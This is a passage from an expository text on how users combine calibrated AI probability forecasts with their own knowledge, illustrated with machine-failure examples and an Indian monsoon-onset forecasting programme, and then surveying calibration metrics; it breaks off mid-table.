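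She can do this only if the operator publishes the base rate. If she had guessed that the system's base rate was 50%, the likelihood ratio would have been 4 and her answer 17%. If she had guessed 2%, the ratio would have been 196 and her answer 91%. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.25, she would service the machine under the second guess but not under the first.

The same arithmetic applies to the machine operator who had heard a bearing grinding and put the chance of failure at 50%. A forecast of 5% has a likelihood ratio of 0.21, so her probability should fall to 17% if the system's sensors missed the noise. If the sensors picked it up and the system allowed for it, her probability should fall to 5%. A factory with a threshold of 0.1 should service the machine at 17% but not at 5%.

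If the forecast had been 30%, she should have become more worried. Because 30% is above the 20% base rate, it is evidence for the event, with a likelihood ratio of 1.7, and it raises her probability from 50% to 63%. Many people would instead average 50% and 30% to get 40%, which moves in the wrong direction.

Private knowledge can also make a forecast more valuable. The factory at 0.9 gained nothing from the system because even an 80% forecast was too low to justify a service. Suppose its staff hear a noise before 80% of failures and in 20% of other weeks, and that the noise is unrelated to the system's errors. The noise alone raises the chance of failure only to 50%. A noise and an 80% forecast together raise it to 94%, so the factory carries out a service in those weeks. The gain is only about 0.003 a week, but neither the noise nor the forecast was worth anything to this factory on its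 own.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds is correct only if the forecast and the private knowledge are independent given the outcome. Among weeks that end in a failure, the private knowledge must not help predict which forecast the system gives, and the same must hold among weeks that don't. The engineer's rebuild meets this condition if it doesn't change the system's readings for failing or healthy machines. The vibration sensor fails it completely, because in this example the system always gives 30% or 80% in a noisy week.

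Suppose the sensor is noisy and the system gives 30%. The correct probability is 30%, because the forecast already includes everything the sensor shows. A user who starts from the sensor's 42.5% and applies the forecast's likelihood ratio counts the sensor's evidence twice and gets 56%. When the forecast is 80%, the same method gives 92%. In quiet weeks, when the sensor and the forecast both give 5%, it gives 1%, which is too low. Double counting pushes the probability too far in the direction the shared evidence supports.

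Double counting can leave a user worse off than having no forecast. If the factory at 0.5 double counts, it believes the probability is 56% in weeks when the forecast is 30%, and it services in those weeks too. It then pays 0.23 a week, like the overcautious factory, instead of the 0.20 it paid without the forecast.

Correlation neglect means treating overlapping sources as if they were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses it for people who receive AI recommendations, and finds that extra information never harms a user who applies Bayes' rule correctly but can harm one who misjudges the overlap. Users who want to combine the forecast with their own evidence therefore need to know what the system measures as well as the base rate. If the operator listed vibration among the system's inputs, the factory with the sensor could set its own reading aside.

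### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

The Indian programme of 2025 faced this problem with too many users to ask each one what they knew. Aitken and colleagues assume that some farmers correctly combine a forecast with their own knowledge, while others think the forecaster has already included that knowledge and use the probability as given. They wanted a guarantee that would cover both groups.

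Their Proposition 2 gives two conditions. The forecast must be calibrated, and it must incorporate all the information that the farmer believes the forecaster shares. Write ω for the weather, ξ for the forecast and S for the information the farmer believes to be shared. The second condition is then

P(ω | ξ, S) = P(ω | ξ),

which means that someone who has seen the forecast would learn nothing more about the weather from S. If both conditions hold, the proposition has three parts:

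- No farmer is worse off on average for receiving the forecasts.
- A farmer can be better off only if the forecasts contain something that farmer did not know.
- If they do, there is some decision problem for which that farmer would be better off.

The proof uses the second condition, which implies that the correct probability given all the available information is P(ω | ξ). By calibration, this equals the number in the forecast, so a farmer who simply adopts that number has the belief that Bayes' rule would have produced. A user with correct beliefs can't lose on average by receiving a forecast. The third part follows from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on comparing sources of information.

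The constant forecast of 20% fails the second condition. Given the forecast and the sensor, the true probability is 5% in quiet weeks and 42.5% in noisy weeks. The original AI system passes because once the factory has its forecast of 5%, 30% or 80%, the sensor doesn't change the probability.

The words "believes to be shared" matter because a user can be wrong about what information the forecast includes. If the machine operator mistakenly thinks the AI system detected the grinding bearing, she will drop her own evidence and accept 5% when her true risk is 17%. Aitken and colleagues accept that no forecaster can include every farmer's private knowledge, so they settle for including publicly available information that farmers are likely to have. Their guarantee does not cover a farmer who believes the forecaster used more than that.

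#### A baseline that changes as the rain fails to arrive

The 42% chance for a farmer looking at a dry field on 26 June comes from a statistical model that Aitken and colleagues built. For each area, a square of two degrees of latitude by two of longitude, they took the dates on which the rains began in the past, from 124 years of rain-gauge records, and smoothed them into a probability distribution. Each week without rain, they removed the dates that had passed and rescaled the rest:

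P(starts next week | not started yet) = P(starts next week) / P(not started yet).

The static record gives 9% for the same week, so the formula implies that the rains are still missing on that date in only about one year in five. A user who combined forecasts by odds would get the wrong answer by using the static figure as the base rate. A farmer with a prior of 42% who received a forecast of 42% and believed that its base rate was 9% would calculate 84%, although the forecast contained no new information.

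Aitken and colleagues made the updating model their test. A forecast had to beat it before the programme would send the forecast out.

#### Why the AI models failed on their own

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, compared forecasts from six AI weather models and one conventional model with the historical average date on which the rains begin. In the central monsoon region, most of the models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead were about two days closer to the true date than this average. Some of the models' probabilities were more accurate than the historical record up to three weeks ahead.

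The results were less impressive against the updating baseline. The raw probabilities from NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid of physics and machine learning, were overconfident and did worse than the baseline. Correcting the overconfidence helped, but the model still did not outperform the baseline beyond the first week or two. *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction* (Gupta, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) reports similar overconfidence at high probabilities in models tested on false starts to the monsoon.

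Part of the difficulty is that farmers need to know whether early rain will continue. Because seedlings can die in a dry spell, the programme defined the start of the rains as the first five-day wet spell not followed by a ten-day dry spell within the next 30 days. To forecast a start 15 days ahead, a model has to forecast rainfall for 45 days. Current AI models have no useful skill that far out, whereas a table of past start dates already reflects how often early rain is a false start.

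#### How the blend worked

The programme therefore combined the updating baseline with two AI models, NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS. For each of the next four weeks, the blend used the logarithm of the baseline's odds that the rains would start that week. It also used each AI model's largest predicted five-day rainfall and smallest predicted ten-day rainfall. A regression fitted to past seasons turned these inputs into a probability for each of the four weeks and one for any later start.

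Taking logarithms turns multiplication of odds into addition, so the regression resembles the odds rule with weights estimated from data. These weights can differ by week, so that a prediction of rain counts for more than the historical record in the coming week but for less in the fourth. The regression also includes products of the inputs. If an AI model tends to predict rain when the historical record already favours it, a negative weight on the product of the two corrects for double counting by reducing their combined effect.

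The blend did better over 2000–2024 than every fixed-weight average of the three sources' probabilities, even when Aitken and colleagues chose the weights after seeing the results. A fixed-weight average uses the same weights in week one and week four, and it can't treat a wet spell in mid-May differently from the same wet spell in late June.

#### The scores

Aitken and colleagues used three measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the rains started that week and 0 if they did not. The ranked probability score is similar but gives credit for near misses. If the rains come in week one, predicting week two scores better than predicting week four. AUC is the chance that the forecast gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen week in which the rains began than to a randomly chosen week in which they did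 not.

| Period and comparison | Brier score | Ranked probability score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024, up to four weeks ahead, against the static record | 5–10% better | 20–25% better | 3–5 points higher |
| 2025, against the static record | about 20% better | about 20% better | 20 points higher |

The comparison with the updating baseline matters more. In 2000–2024, the blend's Brier score was about 15% better than that baseline's at one week ahead. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted to four weeks. In a separate test on 1965–1978, the advantage was smaller and lasted only to three weeks. These figures may somewhat overstate the blend's advantage, because the AI models had trained on data from most of the years after 2000 and the team chose the two models partly because they did well in earlier tests.

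The high scores for 2025 came mainly from the static record doing badly, since the blend was only about as accurate as in a normal year. The monsoon reached the southern tip of India eight days early, on 24 May, and then stalled for more than two weeks. But the forecast is likely to matter most in a year like that. According to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), the press was reporting an early monsoon, and farmers had no other forecast of the pause, which the programme predicted three weeks ahead. The report puts the total cost at about 2.7 US cents per farmer. It is not an independent assessment, because the commission's secretariat is based at a Chicago laboratory that helped with the programme.

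Some farmers already had better information than the forecast gave them. In seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had started before the first message went out, and in five others a message arrived one to three days after the start. Messages continued until the weather service officially declared the monsoon, using a different definition. Aitken and colleagues leave these late messages out of the scores.

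Scoring better than the baseline also does not establish the second condition of Proposition 2. The system that gives 80% or 13.3% has a Brier score of 0.120, which is better than the sensor's 0.126, yet it harms the face-value factory at 0.25. It scores better because it identifies the worst weeks, but it does not distinguish quiet weeks from moderately risky ones, as the sensor does. Including the baseline as an input, as the Indian blend does, is better protection than outscoring it, because the regression can then keep the baseline's information.

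### Farmers who expected different things

If prior knowledge matters this much, the same forecast should push people with different priors in different directions. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The value of forecasts*, using 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana in 2022, before the AI programme existed. They randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered a forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against late rains and 100 to a control group. The forecast came from a statistical method developed at a climate institute in Potsdam and reached farmers about 40 days before the rains.

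Each farmer first spread ten beans over a calendar to show when they thought the monsoon would arrive. Burlig and colleagues divided the farmers into three equal groups with early, middle and late priors. An early monsoon means a longer season and better yields, so farmers who expect one tend to invest more. That year's forecast was for an average start, between 11 and 19 June. This was bad news for the early group and good news for the late group, and it roughly matched what the middle group already believed.

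Farmers moved towards the forecast without adopting it outright. Two to three weeks later, beliefs in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the forecast date than in the control villages (p = 0.031, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the forecast had no effect). The changes in behaviour, compared with control farmers who had similar priors, were as follows:

| Outcome | Early prior | Middle prior | Late prior |
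|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% (p = 0.003) | −3% (p = 0.838) | +21% (p = 0.061) |
| Spending on inputs | −9% (p = 0.417) | no clear change | +31% (p = 0.017) |
| Investment index, in standard deviations | −0.08 (p = 0.256) | +0.03 (p = 0.588) | +0.31 (p = 0.001) |
| Quantity harvested | −25% (p = 0.039) | no clear change | +22% (p = 0.187) |

Farmers with late priors were also 17 percentage points more likely to plant a cash crop such as cotton (p = 0.005). Several of the individual estimates are imprecise, especially for spending in the early group, but the difference between the early and late groups on the investment index is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Burlig and colleagues had planned to use two groups but switched to three because about 40% of farmers had priors within the forecast's range of dates. The response also depends on the prior when the analysis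 doesn't divide farmers into groups.

The average effects on farm investment across all farmers were close to zero. An evaluator who had not asked about priors could have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast. The evaluator also could not have inferred the priors from where farmers lived, since 46% of the variation in priors was between farmers in the same village.

This message gave the middle group no reason to change their plans, but the forecast still has value to them because it might have been for a late monsoon in another year.

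The evidence that farmers ended up better off is weaker than the evidence that they changed what they did. Among all forecast farmers, food consumption per person rose by 7% (p = 0.040) and an index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048). Farm profits fell by about 400 dollars in the early group (p = 0.089) and did not measurably change in the late group. Floods in July may explain why the late group's extra investment did not raise profits, since these farmers had planted more valuable crops and lost more of them, but Burlig and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. One season can't settle whether farmers ended up better off, which is one reason Aitken and colleagues prefer to judge a forecast by whether it changes decisions.

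### How experts weigh AI probabilities against their own judgment

The farmers' beliefs moved in the right direction. Establishing whether people's beliefs move by the right amount is harder, because the experimenter has to know how far they should have moved.

In *What if you are not Bayesian?*, Goodwin, Önkal and Stekler (2018) asked MBA students and managers to decide whether to invest in a series of countries. The 54 people in the first experiment read a report on each country's economy and estimated the probability of a recession. They then saw an economic indicator that predicted a recession, were told how reliable it was, and revised their estimate. When the indicator was equally reliable whether or not a recession was coming, people whose initial probability was low overreacted to it, and those whose initial probability was high underreacted. In another experiment, the indicator's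 reliability depended on whether a recession was coming, and people generally revised their estimates too little.

These mistakes seldom led to a bad decision. A wrong probability changes the action only if the user's threshold lies between it and the correct probability. A factory with a threshold of 25% that believes 60% when it should believe 46% services the machine either way. When the action does change, the loss depends on how far the correct probability is from the threshold. A small error therefore loses little, because it can change the action only when the two actions are almost equally good.

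This finding may not apply to experts who work with AI. Participants were told how reliable the indicator was, and had only a short report as evidence of their own. A doctor reading an X-ray looks at the same image as the AI system, so their evidence overlaps, but the doctor isn't told by how much.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the system did not have. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the case.

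It may seem odd that someone can underweight a source and double count it too. The two errors concern different things, and a small extension of the odds rule separates them:

new odds = (prior odds)^b × (likelihood ratio)^c.

Correct updating on independent evidence has b = c = 1. A user with c = 0.5 gives the forecast half its proper weight, so the machine operator with a 50% prior who receives a 5% forecast would move to 31% instead of 17%. Double counting is an error in the likelihood ratio itself, which should be closer to 1 when the user already has part of the evidence behind the forecast.

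The errors can partly cancel. In the sensor example, with a noisy reading and a forecast of 30%, full double counting gives 56%, but with c = 0.5 the result is 49%, so a factory with a threshold of 0.5 correctly leaves the machine alone. Without the forecast, a factory with a threshold of 0.4 services the machine in every noisy week. It should stop doing so in the 30% weeks, which would save it 0.03, but at 49% it keeps servicing, so an informative forecast saves it nothing. Something like this could explain how radiologists can receive useful predictions and do no better on average, although these numbers are invented and are not evidence that it does.

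*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) uses weights of this kind to define automation bias as giving the AI recommendation too much weight relative to one's own information, and automation neglect as giving it too little. In the paper's experiment, participants had their own visual information and received recommendations that were right 82.5% of the time in one state of the world and 70% of the time in the other. These rates imply likelihood ratios of 2.75 for a recommendation of the first state and 4 for a recommendation of the second. A recommendation of the second state is therefore stronger evidence, even though the system is worse at recognising that state, because the system recommends it by mistake less often.

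These rates are enough to work out the correct answer only if the AI recommendation is independent of what the participant saw, given the true state, so even participants who received the rates had to assume this. Users cannot learn from a system's published accuracy, or from a single case, how much its errors overlap with their own.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI system alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance. The factories would then follow the forecast in some weeks and the machine operator's judgment in others. This avoids errors in combining the two, but it loses information when both are informative, as with the factory at 0.9 that needed both a noise and a high forecast.

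Alternatively, a statistical model can combine the information, as the Indian programme did with the date and the dry field. According to Hullman and colleagues, among all cases with the same human estimate, AI probability and combined probability, the event should happen as often as the combined probability states. The AI company could ask each machine operator for her own estimate before showing her the forecast, record what happened, and fit a regression that predicts the outcome from her estimate and the AI probability.

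One factory has about ten failures a year, far too few to learn how well one person can judge a bearing by its sound, so the company would have to pool records from many factories and assume that their staff judge about equally well. It would also have to collect people's estimates before they saw the forecast, since combining the forecast with an estimate that already reflects it would again count the forecast twice.

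## What calibration guarantees, and how to test it

The guarantee for the Indian farmers and the odds rule for combining evidence both assume calibrated forecasts. No real forecast is perfectly calibrated, so it helps to know what users gain from calibration and what they lose when it is imperfect.

### The guarantee and its proof

Take a user who sees only the forecast q and follows a rule that assigns an action r(q) to each forecast. Let u(a, 1) be the utility of action a if the event happens and u(a, 0) its utility if the event does not happen. If the forecasts are calibrated, the event happens in a fraction q of the cases with forecast q, so the rule's average utility is

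Σ P(q) × [q × u(r(q), 1) + (1 − q) × u(r(q), 0)],

where the sum runs over all possible forecasts and P(q) is the share of cases with forecast q. The rule affects each bracket only through the action it assigns to that one forecast, so the best rule makes every bracket as large as possible. But the bracket is just the expected utility of the action when the event has probability q. The best rule is therefore to act as if each forecast were true.

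The proof makes no assumption about u, so the result holds for a risk-neutral factory, a cautious owner and a farmer choosing among several crops, and the operator does not need to know which of them is using the forecast. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) also states the converse, that if treating the forecasts as true is best in every decision problem, the forecasts are calibrated. For example, if events forecast at 30% happened 20% of the time, a factory with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25 would do better to treat that forecast as 20%.

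*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) splits the guarantee into "no regrets" and "no surprises". No regrets means no other rule based on the forecast alone would have done better. No surprises means users get the average result they would calculate from the forecasts. For example, the factory at 0.25 can budget 0.13 a week and will pay that on average.

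The guarantee covers any risk tolerance, but only for one decision at a time. A workshop that could survive one breakdown in a quarter but not three needs to know whether failures tend to cluster. Calibration doesn't show this, because a calibrated system can have failures that are evenly spread or clustered.

### What calibration leaves open

The guarantee applies only to comparisons among rules that use the forecast alone, so it holds even for the constant forecast of 20%, which was less useful to the factory than its own sensor.

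Calibration also guarantees little about any particular case. In a week when the sensor is quiet, the original AI system gives a 5% chance of failure and the constant system gives 20%, yet both are calibrated. Gopalan and Hu point out that the two numbers don't contradict each other, because the systems average over different sets of cases. *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* (2024) treats this as a problem for decision making, since several models can be calibrated overall and still disagree about one person.

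Forecasters usually can't solve this by learning the correct probability for each individual. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) explains that this would take many identical cases, and no two patients are identical. The paper proposes that the forecaster instead accept bets at the odds it states. In the paper's example, Alice gains 10 dollars if a medical product works for her and loses 2 if it doesn't. The forecaster puts the chance that it works at 50%, so she expects to gain 4 dollars. She agrees to pay the forecaster 6 dollars if the product works and to receive 6 if it doesn't. She then gains 4 dollars either way, even if the forecast is wrong for her.

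For a factory that leaves its machine running when the forecast chance of a breakdown is 5%, the equivalent bet is full insurance at a premium of 5% of the loss. The forecaster takes over the risk that the probability is wrong for this machine. The danger is that people who have heard a bearing grinding will buy the most insurance. Zhao and Ermon prove that a forecaster can keep its average loss close to zero in the long run by adjusting a margin around its probabilities in response to past gains and losses. A wider margin makes the bets less generous, so users without inside knowledge pay part of the cost of insuring those who have it.

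A good record is evidence about future cases only if they resemble the past ones. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a formula that bounds how often a sample will greatly understate a predictor's error. If the predictor's probabilities are 20 points too high on average over a large population of cases, at most about 10% of samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. This bound applies to samples drawn without bias from that population. If the operator starts selling to factories that run their machines day and night, events given a 5% probability may happen 10% of the time there, and the old record would not show this.

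### Who loses when a forecast is miscalibrated

Suppose the 5% and 80% forecasts are correct, but the machine fails in only 20% of the weeks when the system gives 30%. The factory whose service cost is 0.25 of the cost of a failure services the machine in those weeks, paying 0.25 to avoid an average loss of 0.20. The system gives 30% in 30% of weeks, so this loss of 0.05 averages 0.015 a week, or 150 euros if a failure costs 10,000.

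The factory at 0.1 loses nothing, because it should service at 20% as well as at 30%. The factory at 0.5 also loses nothing, because it should leave the machine alone in both cases. As with mistaken beliefs, the error changes an action only if the user's threshold lies between the stated and the true probability. For a risk-neutral user in that position, the average loss is

P(q) × |true frequency − C/L|.

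The factory at 0.5 expects to lose 0.30 in those weeks but loses only 0.20.

Risk aversion changes which factory loses from this error. With risk aversion a = 2, the factory with a ratio of 0.25 has a threshold of 10%, so the error no longer affects its decision. The factory with a ratio of 0.5 has a threshold of 27%, which is between 20% and 30%. It pays for services that it would not buy if it knew the true risk, which is as bad for it as a sure expense of 0.036 a week.

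### The reliability diagram and the number of cases

The usual check on calibration is a reliability diagram. The analyst groups cases with the same or similar forecasts, calculates the fraction of each group in which the event happened, and plots it against the group's average forecast. Forecasts are calibrated if their points lie on the diagonal, and too high if their points lie below it. The example would give points at (5%, 5%), (30%, 20%) and (80%, 80%). Users can find the errors that matter to them by drawing a vertical and a horizontal line at their own threshold, because trusting the forecast leads to a wrong action only for points in the upper-left or lower-right quadrant.

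Points also miss the diagonal by chance. If the true probability is p and there are n independent cases, the standard error of the observed fraction is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 5% forecasts this is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 cases and 0.7 points with 1,000. The observed fraction falls within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time, so with 100 cases anything from roughly 1% to 9% is compatible with a correct forecast of 5%. That range is too wide for a user whose threshold is 3.5%.

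One factory receives a 5% forecast about 31 times a year, so it would need more than three years to collect 100 cases and 32 years to collect 1,000. The operator can pool records from many factories, but machines with bearings from the same faulty batch are not independent cases. The other forecasts are rarer and harder to check. With 100 cases at 30%, the standard error is 4.6 points, so an observed rate of 20% would be only 2.2 standard errors below the forecast.

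The operator also needs to see what happens when nobody intervenes. If a factory services its machine whenever the system forecasts a 30% chance of failure, it will record no failures in those weeks, whether or not the forecast was right. The operator has to test the system before customers start acting on its forecasts, or use data from customers who keep running their machines without servicing them.

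### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between the forecast and the true frequency, weighted by how often each forecast occurs:

ECE = Σ P(q) × |true frequency at q − q|.

If events forecast at 30% happen 20% of the time, the ECE is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. It is also 0.03 if events forecast at 5% happen 10% of the time and the other forecasts are calibrated, since 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The first error harms factories with ratios between 0.20 and 0.30, and the second harms those with ratios between 0.05 and 0.10. So an operator can't tell from the ECE which customers are harmed.

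Gopalan and Hu also show that a tiny change in the forecasts can cause a large change in the ECE. Suppose one machine never fails and another fails every week. A system that gives both a 50% chance of failure each week is calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If it instead gives 49.9% for the machine that never fails and 50.1% for the other, the ECE jumps to 0.499, because each forecast is now compared with the failure rate of one machine rather than the average of both.

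Analysts usually sort forecasts into bins of equal width and treat each bin as one forecast, but the measured error can depend on the number of bins. With 11 bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the error is 0. With 10 bins, they fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and if the analyst rounds each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, the error is 0.45.

Bins are hard to avoid when a system can give any probability between 0 and 1, because almost every forecast occurs only once and the observed frequency for a single case is either 0 or 1. Even with few distinct forecasts, the measured ECE is too high on average, because chance deviations in either direction count as errors. If a perfectly calibrated system forecasts 5% for 100 cases, the observed frequency will differ from 5% by about 1.7 percentage points on average.

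Gopalan and Hu discuss an alternative, smooth calibration error, which gives neighbouring forecasts similar weights, so errors at 49.9% and 50.1% largely cancel. It roughly measures how far the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated, and it is close to 0 for the two machines.

### The Brier score as an average over users

The Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, has a simple interpretation in terms of the cost-loss rule.

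If users all trust the same forecast q, face a loss of 1, and have cost-loss ratios t spread evenly from 0 to 1, we can compare each user's expense with what they would have paid had they known the outcome.

- If the event does not happen, users with t below q have wasted t on protection. The average over all users is q²/2.
- If the event happens, users with t above q lose 1 when protection would have cost t, so they pay 1 − t too much. The average over all users is (1 − q)²/2.

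In both cases this is half the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so the Brier score is twice the average excess expense. The original AI system has a Brier score of 0.1075, which means users with evenly spread ratios pay on average about 0.054 a week more than they would with perfect forecasts.

Even spacing is a strong assumption. It puts half of the ratios in this average above 0.5, while the highest ratio Richardson found in studies of real decisions was 0.125. An operator that knows roughly where its users' thresholds lie should average over those thresholds instead.

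The averaging extends to other decisions. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues use the fact that every proper rule is a weighted mixture of simple rules with one threshold each. Any user's choice about a yes-or-no event splits into single-threshold choices in the same way. For example, a farmer who can plant none, half or all of a field has one threshold for starting to plant and another for planting the rest. A forecast that does well at every threshold therefore does well for every user, including users who have many options or dislike risk.

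Höltgen notes that the Brier score combines calibration with sharpness, which is how much information the forecasts carry. The calibration part is the average squared distance between forecasts and true frequencies. It is 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.003 when three in ten cases get a "30%" forecast and 20% of those cases fail. The total score is then 0.0955, better than the calibrated system's 0.1075, but only because failures are rarer, so Brier scores are comparable only when they come from the same cases.

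### Calibration decision loss

Calibration decision loss directly measures the harm to users from trusting a miscalibrated forecast. For one user, it is the average utility of the best decision rule based on the forecast minus the average utility of trusting the forecast. The overall measure is the largest such difference for any user, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

When the AI says 30% but the true risk is 20%, the worst-off factory has a ratio just below 0.30. It loses an average of almost 0.10 in 30% of weeks, or about 0.03 a week overall. The overall measure is higher, at about 0.043, because it includes users for whom both actions are gambles. Such a user might choose between a bet that pays 1 if the machine fails and a bet that pays 0.43 if it doesn't. At a true risk of 20%, the first bet yields about 0.14 less on average.

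The calibration decision loss is never more than twice the ECE and never less than its square. If the ECE is small, no user loses much by trusting the forecasts, but users may also lose little when it is large. Gopalan and Hu give an example in which forecasts are spread evenly over almost the whole range and every one is too high by the same small amount ε, so the ECE is ε. A user makes a mistake only when the forecast is within ε above their threshold. This happens in about a fraction ε of cases, and each mistake loses them little. The worst loss is therefore at most about ε², or roughly 0.0025 when every forecast is 5 points too high. Errors do far more harm when they are concentrated on one common forecast.

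A large decision loss can also mean a missed opportunity. With forecasts of 49.9% for the sound machine and 50.1% for the faulty one, a factory with a threshold of 0.4 services both and pays 0.4 per machine. Servicing only the faulty one would have reduced the average to 0.2 per machine, so its loss from trusting the forecasts is 0.2. But it would also have paid 0.4 per machine with the perfectly calibrated forecast of 50% for both.

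#### Why it is hard to measure

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes that a calibration measure should be possible to estimate from a limited number of cases, and that a small value should guarantee good decisions. Calibration decision loss meets only the second requirement. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show why with the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, every forecast is different, so some rule would have mapped each one to the correct outcome. Judged against that rule, the forecaster appears to have a decision loss of at least 1/9, however large the sample.

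Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues respond by restricting the rules that count. The loss can be estimated from a reasonable number of cases if users may relabel forecasts only in ways that keep them in order, but not if they may use any relabelling that changes gradually with the forecast. Bairaktari and colleagues object that order-preserving rules miss overconfidence. This seems mistaken, because correcting an overconfident forecaster means raising the low forecasts and lowering the high ones, which keeps them in order. These rules do miss forecasts that are in the wrong order, such as when events given a 40% chance happen more often than events given a 60% chance.

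Bairaktari and colleagues instead have users round the forecast before acting, so that many cases share the same rounded value and the operator can check each value. In the simplest version, the number of bins is about the cube root of the number of cases, so 1,000 cases support 10 bins and a million support 100. Their own measure uses soft bins and has a smaller estimation error. The invented system needs none of this because it gives only three probabilities.

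An operator who finds an error can often repair it without retraining the system. A common method, pool adjacent violators, replaces each forecast with its observed frequency and merges neighbouring groups whose frequencies are in the wrong order. For example, if 20% forecasts came true 22% of the time and an equal number of 30% forecasts came true 18% of the time, both would become 20%. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues prove that, for every proper scoring rule, this one correction does nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction for that rule. The operator therefore does not need a separate correction for each customer.

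### Calibration within groups

A forecast can be calibrated over all users but wrong for each of them. Suppose half of the 30% forecasts go to factories with old machines, which fail 40% of the time, and half to factories with new machines, which fail 20% of the time. The operator's reliability diagram would look perfect, because the average failure rate is 30%. But a factory with a new machine and a ratio of 0.25 would service it too readily and lose 0.015 a week, and one with an old machine and a ratio of 0.35 would lose the same amount by not servicing it when it should.

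Gopalan and Hu describe a medical version, in which a predictor is miscalibrated for patients with a particular history, but there are too few of them to affect the overall figures. They recommend multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. The operator has to choose the groups, and each needs enough cases. Splitting 1,000 cases of a 5% forecast into ten equal groups raises the standard error from 0.7 percentage points for the full set to 2.2 for each group.

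The condition that protected farmers who take forecasts at face value is a requirement of this kind. The forecast must be calibrated within groups defined by the information users believe they share with the forecaster. The constant 20% forecast fails this requirement because it is too high in quiet weeks and too low in noisy ones. A forecast calibrated in both groups would have to distinguish them, at least on average. This is why calibration within a rich enough set of groups also makes a forecast informative, as Gopalan and Hu report.

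### Acting on a partly calibrated forecast

Users often know only that a forecast has passed certain tests. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) works out how a cautious user should act on such a forecast. For each decision rule, the user finds the lowest average result under any true frequencies consistent with the tests, then picks the rule for which that result is highest.

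Suppose the operator promises only that the average forecast, 20%, matches the overall failure rate. If the factory at 0.25 trusts the individual forecasts, it services at 30% and 80% and expects to pay 0.13 a week. But the promise would still be true if every failure came in the weeks with a 5% forecast. The factory would then pay 0.10 for useless services and 0.20 for breakdowns, a total of 0.30. If it never services, it pays 0.20 whichever weeks the failures come in. No other rule has a lower worst-case cost, so a cautious factory should continue not to service.

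Suppose the operator also promises that the average forecast is right both in the weeks when the factory would service the machine and in the weeks when it wouldn't. This is called decision calibration. The "30%" and "80%" forecasts might each be wrong, as long as the machine fails in 42.5% of those weeks combined. Trusting the forecasts now costs 0.13 for certain, and no other rule has a better worst case. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, in general, once a forecast is decision-calibrated for a user, the best cautious rule is to act on it as if it were true. This remains the best cautious rule when the forecast passes stronger tests.

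This result makes the operator's task much easier if the operator knows its users' thresholds. For the factory, whose threshold is 0.25, the operator has to check two averages rather than every probability. The result matters even more for forecasts of many outcomes at once, where full calibration takes an impractical amount of data.

Kiyani and colleagues also tested a cautious rule that relies on a weak property many models acquire automatically when trained to minimise squared error. On two datasets, the rule did better than trusting the forecasts when conditions changed in a way that preserved this property, and only slightly worse when conditions did not change.

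A cautious user may want to limit either the worst expected expense or the worst regret, meaning the gap between the user's expense and that of the best action. Choosing between them is another choice of risk attitude. Suppose a factory knows that each forecast is wrong by at most 10 points. To limit its worst expected expense, it should add 10 points to every forecast before applying its threshold. To limit its worst regret, it should use the forecast unchanged unless it is within 10 points of 0 or 1. Kiyani and colleagues cite earlier work by Rothblum and Yona that used the regret criterion for yes-or-no decisions.

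### Comparing two predictors for every user

Operators often have to choose between two imperfectly calibrated systems. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, define the informativeness gap of one predictor over another as the largest advantage the first gives any user who trusts it, with stakes scaled to a common size. If the gap of B over A is zero, no such user does better with B than with A.

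Every decision about a yes-or-no event can be built from threshold decisions, so the test needs only the expense calculations used for the factories. For each ratio t, the tester records an expense of t in every case with a forecast above t. In the other cases, the tester records 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average of these values is the average expense for a user with that ratio who trusts the system. Predictor A is at least as good as B for every user if A's average is no higher than B's at every ratio. The gap of B over A is twice the largest amount by which B's average is below A's at any ratio. The factor of 2 comes from the scale used for the gap, which allows users to have something at stake whichever action they choose.

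The previous section compared a sensor, which in effect gives 5% or 42.5%, with a system that gives 13.3% or 80%. Both are calibrated. Their expenses are:

| Cost-loss ratio | Sensor | System giving 13.3% or 80% |
|---|---|---|
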